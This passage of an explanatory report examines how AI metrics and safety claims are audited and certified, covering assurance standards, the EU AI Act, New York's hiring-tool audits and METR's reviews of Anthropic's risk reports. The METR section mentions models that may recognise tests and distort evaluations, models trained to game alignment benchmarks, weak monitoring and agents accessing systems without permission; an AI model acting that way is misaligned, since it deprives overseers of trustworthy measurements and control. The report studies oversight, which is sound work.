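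The IAASB also rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, but it presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. Practitioners therefore don't have to question every statute, but a legislature's poor choice of metric can pass through an assurance engagement with little scrutiny.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

A practitioner can offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level", then give a positive opinion, for example that the maker has stated the 88% correctly in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept more risk, and report only whether anything came to their attention that suggests the figure is materially wrong.

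In a limited assurance engagement on the chatbot, the practitioner might ask how the maker sampled the questions and recalculate the 88% from its records. For reasonable assurance, they would also have to examine the maker's controls, such as those that stop staff from deleting bad conversations before the judge grades them, and might regrade a fresh sample. Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage, so a buyer can't translate "reasonable assurance" into 95% confidence.

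Reasonable and limited assurance both require suitable criteria, so a maker can't make a bad metric acceptable by paying for limited assurance, the weaker level. It also can't switch to limited assurance just because it lacks the evidence for reasonable assurance.

### The EU AI Act's three provisions

The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to define, declare and justify their metrics, with these duties set out in three different places. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires makers to test a system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Setting the metric and pass mark first, as the researchers in the IDx-DR eye trial did, makes it harder to pick whichever metric gives the best result. But the Act doesn't require makers to file these choices with anyone beforehand,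 so a maker could run informal tests, see which metric gives a good result, and then define it before the official test.

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and requires makers to declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. It leaves measurement methods for later, directing the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks and measurement methods with the help of metrology and benchmarking authorities. Under the IAASB's standards, "appropriate" is too vague to be a suitable criterion on its own, so a practitioner could not provide assurance without the maker's metric and threshold.

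The provision closest to requiring a metric audit is in Annex IV, which lists the contents of the maker's technical documentation. Point 4, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a description of "the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system". To answer this properly, a maker would have to explain the consequences of each kind of error and why the metric reflects them. The technical documentation is for authorities and any outside assessor, while buyers such as hospitals and employers get the instructions for use, so they will see the metric but may not see the argument for it.

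A regulator can easily check that this description exists, but judging it takes expertise. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, sorts the duties in its *Article 15* guide into yes-or-no checks and matters that need contextual assessment. It puts the suitability of accuracy thresholds in the second group.

Article 15 also addresses feedback loops, but only in systems that continue to learn after launch. That clause wouldn't cover the hospital alert system described earlier, whose predictive value fell because doctors acted on its alerts. Article 15 also requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life, and an inspector who applied this literally could penalise the alert system for a decline that resulted from helping patients.

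### Who does the checking in Europe

Under the Act, an organization outside the company, called a notified body, must assess some types of system before sale but not others.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | A notified body, under the law for that product | August 2, 2028 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies the official European standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
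| Most other stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit | The maker | December 2, 2027 |

These dates, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, reflect an amendment from July 2026. The rules for stand-alone systems had been due to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists late standards and delays in setting up national assessment systems among the reasons complying had become harder than expected.

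The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for these standards. One standard, EN 18228, covers risk management, and the German engineering association VDE already treats it as a guide to meeting the Act's requirements. Another is meant to cover accuracy and robustness. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a maker who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Without such standards, makers of biometric systems can't choose to assess their own systems, so the delay affects both who checks the metric and how they check it.

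The accuracy standard will have to cover products as different as exam marking and credit scoring, so it will probably set out how to choose and report a metric and let each product's maker set the minimum acceptable score. That would be useful, but for most hiring tools, the seller would decide both what counts as accurate and whether the tool is accurate enough.

### What an ISO certificate covers

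Buyers may also see certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those management systems. Neither standard provides for certifying a model or a score. A company could hold a valid 42001 certificate and still judge its document screener on accuracy, provided it followed its own procedures for choosing and reviewing metrics.

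The standard that deals most directly with metrics is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification for measuring and reporting the performance of machine-learning classifiers. It helps different laboratories calculate the same figure in the same way, but it can't be used to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed tumour. In the IAASB's terms, it improves reliability much more than relevance.

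### New York's fixed formula

New York City has taken almost the opposite approach to hiring tools. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The formula comes from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

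impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the DCWP's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can comply by publishing it, although the US federal agencies that enforce employment discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

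A fixed formula prevents employers from choosing a flattering metric and, in principle, lets job seekers compare employers. But it doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool identifies good employees. A tool that picked candidates at random would tend to have ratios close to 1. In another of the DCWP's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor compares the scores of different groups. The calculation doesn't test whether the score measures culture fit, or whether culture fit is relevant to the job.

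The median can also hide the bias the law was meant to reveal. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33 that the required audit of a scoring tool wouldn't show.

The DCWP's rule lists what an audit must include "at a minimum", so auditors may examine more. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that auditors rarely do. The study covered 116 of these audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024, and nearly all reported results only for the groups the law names.

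By definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Some audits used invented test data, which the rule allows when there isn't enough real data. In at least one of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results contained no information about the tool.

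Missing data was a much more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move the results. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom were selected, and the sex or race of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

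In the DCWP's own example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, a ratio of 0.84. It also assesses 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be as low as 0.51 or as high as 1.27. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% under the more plausible assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

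Where employers had published audits two years in a row, the lack of version numbers made it hard to tell whether a change in the ratio came from a new tool or new applicants. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed", including some for which most applicants' demographic data was missing. The researchers found no audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### The Comptroller's findings

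In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The DCWP had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

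The DCWP relied on complaints to learn of violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

These are failures to enforce the rule as written, so better enforcement won't address what the rule leaves out. Even if the DCWP had found all 17 problems, an employer could still score people for culture fit and have a compliant audit. The best arrangement might combine the cities' and countries' approaches by fixing the metric in law, so that results are comparable, and requiring an Annex IV-style justification that an outsider has to review.

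### What a certificate could state

A certifier can usefully certify a metric only for a particular claim, under conditions that a reader can check. Suppose the insurer tests the chatbot on 5,000 of its own customers' questions. The LLM judge grades every answer, and claims staff independently grade a random 500. The certificate might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 85% of the chatbot's answers are correct. The insurer set this figure before the test. |
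| Population | Questions typed in English by home insurance customers over three named months |
| Metric | Share of answers that state the policy terms correctly and leave out nothing the customer needs |
| Grader version | A named version of the judge, with its instructions, adjusted using the staff's grades |
| Uncertainty | 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 85.4% to 90.6% |
| Exclusions | Questions passed to staff (with their number), complaints, and other languages |
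| Expiry | Six months after issue |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A new version of the chatbot or judge, a change in policy terms, a failed check on the anchor set, or evidence that the maker withheld results |

The interval is based on assumed figures: the judge passed 87.2% of all the answers and 436 of the 500 in the sample, the staff passed 440 of those 500, and the two disagreed on 40. If staff had graded only 200 answers, with the same rates of agreement, the interval would have started at about 84%. The certifier would then have had to refuse the claim, even though the chatbot was no worse.

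Most of the entries are facts that a certifier can verify. Whether the metric suits the insurer is a judgement, and the certificate should name whoever made that judgement. When someone designs criteria for a particular case, the IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. Here, the insurer would sign a statement that it accepts this definition of "correct". This would stop the insurer and the maker from each claiming later that the other had chosen the definition, though it wouldn't make the definition right.

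The FDA follows the same principle when it qualifies measuring tools for a stated context of use, and the IOSCO principles similarly require a financial benchmark's administrator to explain significant changes. Local Law 144 sets an expiry date for audits but has no equivalent of the last row, so an audit from January can remain valid until the next January even if the vendor replaces the model in February.

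### What reports leave out

Developers and outside evaluators publish many evaluation reports, but these often lack the information a certificate would need. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. An audit card would cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the client selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The auditors would also state their assumptions and limitations and justify their choices.

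Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, giving each item 0 if it was missing, 1 for minimal reporting and 2 for full reporting. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it. It was only 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection and payment. Twelve of the reports mentioned the auditors' expertise, but only three mentioned their background.

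The scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that said nobody had reviewed its methods, and explained why, would get full marks for that part. Even so, readers of most of these reports couldn't have told whether the auditors had seen enough of the system to support their conclusions.

The format also includes "obsolescence criteria", which are events that make the findings out of date, such as substantial further training, a change in the system's components or a new setting. These events could serve directly as grounds for withdrawing a certificate.

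### An early test of AI assurance

A certificate also needs a repeatable process. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a four-part prototype from Carnegie Mellon University. It includes a matrix showing who is responsible for each stage of a system's life and interview questions for checking whether those people did their jobs. The assessor then rates the system against a table of good practices and writes a report on a template adapted from business accounting.

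The researchers tested the prototype on a large company's tool for tagging documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. The tests also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of the assessment within a project matters.

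This evidence is encouraging but limited. The designers of the process also ran both trials, and testing two systems can't show how often the process would miss a bad metric. The researchers say it needs larger and longer studies. They also assume, but don't try to prove, that better processes lead to better systems.

Their idea of assurance is more collaborative than the accountants', because assessors recommend improvements during a project. The IAASB does not count consulting as assurance. Early advice is valuable because it could prevent a poor metric from reaching a buyer, but an assessor who recommends a metric shouldn't later certify it.

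### Withdrawing a certificate

Certification also requires someone willing to withdraw it, and British crime figures provide a precedent. The UK Statistics Authority certifies official figures that meet its code of practice. In January 2014, it withdrew that certification, then called "National Statistics" status, from police-recorded crime figures for England and Wales.

The formula was simple, since police forces counted offences under national rules. But recorded crime had been falling faster than crime measured by a large household survey of people's own experiences. Police officers had also told a parliamentary committee that performance targets put pressure on their colleagues to record fewer or less serious offences.

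The government's statisticians kept publishing the police figures without the certification, while the household survey stayed certified. Researchers who needed local figures could still use the police figures, with a clear warning. An AI certifier could similarly leave a score on the public record and mark it as no longer certified.

The Authority also acted before anyone knew the size of the problem. That November, police inspectors published their estimate that forces had failed to record about 19% of the crimes reported to them. If the rules had required proof that the figures were wrong, the certification would probably have lasted at least ten months longer. A certificate for an AI metric should therefore allow withdrawal when the evidence behind it is no longer trustworthy, even if nobody yet knows the correct number.

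## Who checks the auditor, and how far can a metric audit be trusted?

An audit of a metric is a measurement too. Someone writes code, draws a sample, scores it and reports a number, so an audit can go wrong in most of the ways a benchmark can. Its mistakes are harder to notice, because people read the audit to find out whether the benchmark works and usually have nothing to check the audit against.

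Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe in *Auditing the Audit* how this happened to them while they were running perturbation tests on five safety benchmarks, editing the questions to see how the scores changed. The benchmarks test whether models repeat common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), show social bias (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs), recognise hate speech (ToxiGen) and refuse harmless requests (XSTest).

For each model and benchmark, the researchers calculated the average change in score after edits to a question's meaning. They divided this by the average change after edits to the wording or the format, whichever was larger. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the score depends on what a question means rather than on its wording or format. But their code repeatedly produced believable numbers that were wrong.

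### Five failures that leave no trace

Li and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds. Someone reading only the final results would have missed all of them.

| Failure | What happened | What a reader might have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Edits never reach the scorer | A formatting edit on TruthfulQA and BBQ changed a field that the scoring program didn't read, so it scored the original question every time. | The model isn't affected by formatting. |
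| The program can't read the answers | A text-matching program could read only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong. | Formatting affects what the model knows. |
| The scoring rule is wrong | On CrowS-Pairs, the program counted the stereotypical sentence as the correct one. Mistral scored 99%. | Mistral is almost perfectly fair. |
| The margin of error ignores pairing | The program resampled original and edited questions separately, as if they were unrelated. One ratio of about 9.5 had an interval 26 wide. | The result is too uncertain to use. |
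| The ratio doesn't suit the benchmark | BBQ checks that answers stay the same when a question names a different social group. Qwen's did, which gave a ratio of zero. | The benchmark is broken. |

The fourth case is the weakest. It comes from a Llama model that the researchers later dropped, and they never compared the two ways of resampling on the same data. In the fifth case, Qwen got 34% of the three-option BBQ questions right, about what guessing would achieve, so its unchanged answers could mean that it was fair or that it couldn't do the task. This ambiguity isn't a bug, and no repair to the scoring would resolve it.

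Repairs also caused problems. The researchers had fixed the formatting edit in one file and confirmed that it nearly always took effect there, but the scoring program built its questions in another file. A later repair gave ToxiGen a scorer that looked for the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic" among the model's 50 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). Usually neither label was there, so the scorer used a default answer, and edits to wording and format appeared to have exactly zero effect. The researchers discovered the problem only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

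### Six checks and ten pairs

Li and colleagues propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it.

| Check | To pass | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Edits reach the scorer | Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scorer's input unchanged, and any text-matching program can read at least 95% of answers | Partly in place |
| Better than guessing | The unedited score beats a trivial baseline by two standard errors | In place |
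| No division by almost nothing | Edits to wording or format move the score by at least 0.02 | In place |
| Paired uncertainty | Each edited question stays with its original when the program resamples | In place |
| Type of benchmark stated | The auditor states whether a change of meaning should change the answer | Proposed |
| Repairs tested | Every repair comes with an inspection of the scorer's output and a test that fails on the old bug | Proposed |

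Li and colleagues applied this procedure to two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on the five benchmarks, and confirmed none of the ten model-benchmark pairs. Three pairs were ineligible, because the edits didn't change the scorer's input or because the ratio didn't suit the benchmark. Three relied on a scorer that nobody had validated, and two failed a numerical check. The remaining two, both on TruthfulQA, passed every check in operation, with ratios of 13.0 and 8.3, but Li and colleagues class them as exploratory.

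No pair could have been confirmed, whatever the data looked like, because a pair has to pass all six checks and two of them were only proposals. The absence of confirmed pairs is therefore not evidence that any of the five benchmarks is invalid, and Li and colleagues make no such claim.

This is one small case study, with 200 questions per benchmark and one prompt template. It includes only failures the researchers ran into themselves, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often. The thresholds are rough. A change of 0.02 is enough to pass the third check, although two standard errors on 200 questions can reach 0.07. Even a confirmed pair would show only that changes in meaning move the score a lot, not that they move it in the right direction.

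The most useful proposal, and the one that takes the least effort, is from Li and colleagues, who want auditors to publish a log of every bug they found. The log would record how they found each bug, what the wrong number looked like, whether a repair had introduced it, and how far the fix moved the result. Without a log, readers can't tell whether the auditors checked carefully for bugs or didn't look at all.

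### Who picks and pays the auditor

Li and colleagues audited their own work and chose to publish their bugs. An auditor working for a company has less reason to be open, particularly if the company can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan carried out with the state regulator at 473 plants. About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The rest were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff did back-checks, repeating a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors were paid more if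 their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives were more at fault than the people. In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop that came mainly from the worst polluters.

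Some of this could carry over to AI. A regulator could charge vendors a levy, use it to pay auditors, and assign the auditors by lot. Back-checks would be easy to add. If a second team regrades a random fifth of an auditor's work, the chance that it rechecks at least one of *k* false entries is about 1 − 0.8^*k*. This chance is 20% for one false entry and 89% for ten, so back-checks deter repeated falsification much better than a single false entry. New York's hiring audits would be a good place to start, because anyone with the applicant data can recalculate an impact ratio.

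The comparison is weaker for the choice of metric. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but no measurement can settle whether accuracy was the right metric for a document screener. Back-checks would catch an auditor who invented the 96%, but they would clear one who honestly verified it, even if accuracy was the wrong metric. Gujarat also had a regulator with the power to close plants and a pool of licensed auditors who could replace one another, whereas few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. And because the trial introduced most of its reforms together, it can't show whether central payment would work without back-checks.

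### What METR could see

An honest auditor also needs access to the evidence and the skill to judge it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how difficult that judgement can be. It makes eight claims to support the conclusion that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by acting on aims their developers didn't intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also acknowledges, as a limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. An auditor therefore has to judge an argument built on many measurements, some of which the models may have distorted.

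In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

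The reviewers' best guess was that the risk in July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This greatly weakens the report as evidence, because methods that would probably give the same answer if the risk were higher can't show that it is low. The reviewers' own estimate also wouldn't carry over to a more capable model, since it rests mainly on the current models' limited abilities.

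The reviewers had access to the internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, addresses the same weakness. Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact sensitive information.

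METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR saw far more than it had for the October review, but its readers have to take much of the acceleration estimate on trust.

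SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough to deserve that trust, arguing that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to step aside. Anthropic has since given up its veto, but METR still needs the company's permission to be on site, whereas a bank can't turn its examiners away. Legal authority isn't enough on its own, though, since the OCC had it and still failed to follow up the warnings about JPMorgan's London traders.

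Auditors' competence may be the harder problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

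### The White House accord

Demand for AI auditors is about to grow. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord names no auditors and has no legal force, according to *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026).

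The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the administration agreed on the dates below. The dates appear in a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and in a list by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
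| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan for introducing technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies can therefore hire their auditors a month before they have any standards to audit against, and those standards will be internal. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

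The accord is equally vague about what to measure. According to the White House, the controls should monitor alignment "around critical areas" so that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways". This wording gives an auditor no metric, test or pass mark. A company could supply a metric, such as the share of agent sessions in which a model opened a system it had no permission to use, but it would then be choosing the measure for its own audit. Wheeler (2026) similarly objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

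Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report on them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would favour firms like it. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor who also wants rules acknowledges that they would protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals.

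The criticism is still correct, and the commitments announced in December don't answer it, because they set a date for hiring an auditor but don't specify the auditor's qualifications. People with less to gain from the criticism share some of the concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

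Qualified people may also be scarce. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that an Illinois AI safety law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess a whole system. The American accountants' institute and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, try to combine both kinds of expertise in a joint product that pairs an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. Auditing a metric also takes knowledge of measurement, which neither group necessarily has.

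### Where the chain of checkers stops

If every auditor needs an auditor, the checking never ends. Other professions have found practical places to stop.

Testing laboratories rely on accreditation, in which an outside body assesses their competence. The assessment may require a laboratory to analyse samples prepared with known contents, so no further laboratory has to confirm the answer. AI auditors could take the same kind of test on a benchmark with planted faults, such as wrong reference answers and edits that never reach the scorer. The error rates of automated benchmark auditors came from a similar test, which compared their findings with faults that experts had already fixed.

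Accountants who audit companies face inspection and liability. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect firms that audit listed companies. In 2023, its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the share across all audits is probably lower. But these auditors were licensed professionals with detailed standards, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI auditors to do better at first.

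Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful even when no one inspects its work. Under US securities law, investors can sue an auditor that approved misleading accounts in a share offering, and the auditor must then show that it investigated reasonably. A court can apply that test because accountants largely agree on what a reasonable investigation involves. If Cotra is right, people who assess the risk of losing control of AI have no such agreement. The White House accord creates no comparable duty, since it isn't legally binding.

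Replication doesn't need a higher authority, and it can even estimate what both auditors missed. Suppose one team finds 30 faulty tasks in a benchmark, and a second team working separately finds 25, of which 15 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults, which puts the total at 50:

estimated total = 30 × 25 / 15 = 50

Together the teams have found 40 faults, so about ten remain. This method, which is much like the one ecologists use to count fish, assumes that the two teams' misses are unrelated. If both tend to overlook the same subtle faults, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Two teams using the same scoring code would both have missed Li and colleagues' edits that never reached the scorer. A second auditor should therefore write its own code and, where possible, use a different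 judge.

Outsiders can replicate an audit only if enough of it is published. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it published its original review, an updated one, and the differences between them. Outsiders can't repeat the November assessment in the same way because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. But a second evaluator could examine the same material under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it reached the same estimate.
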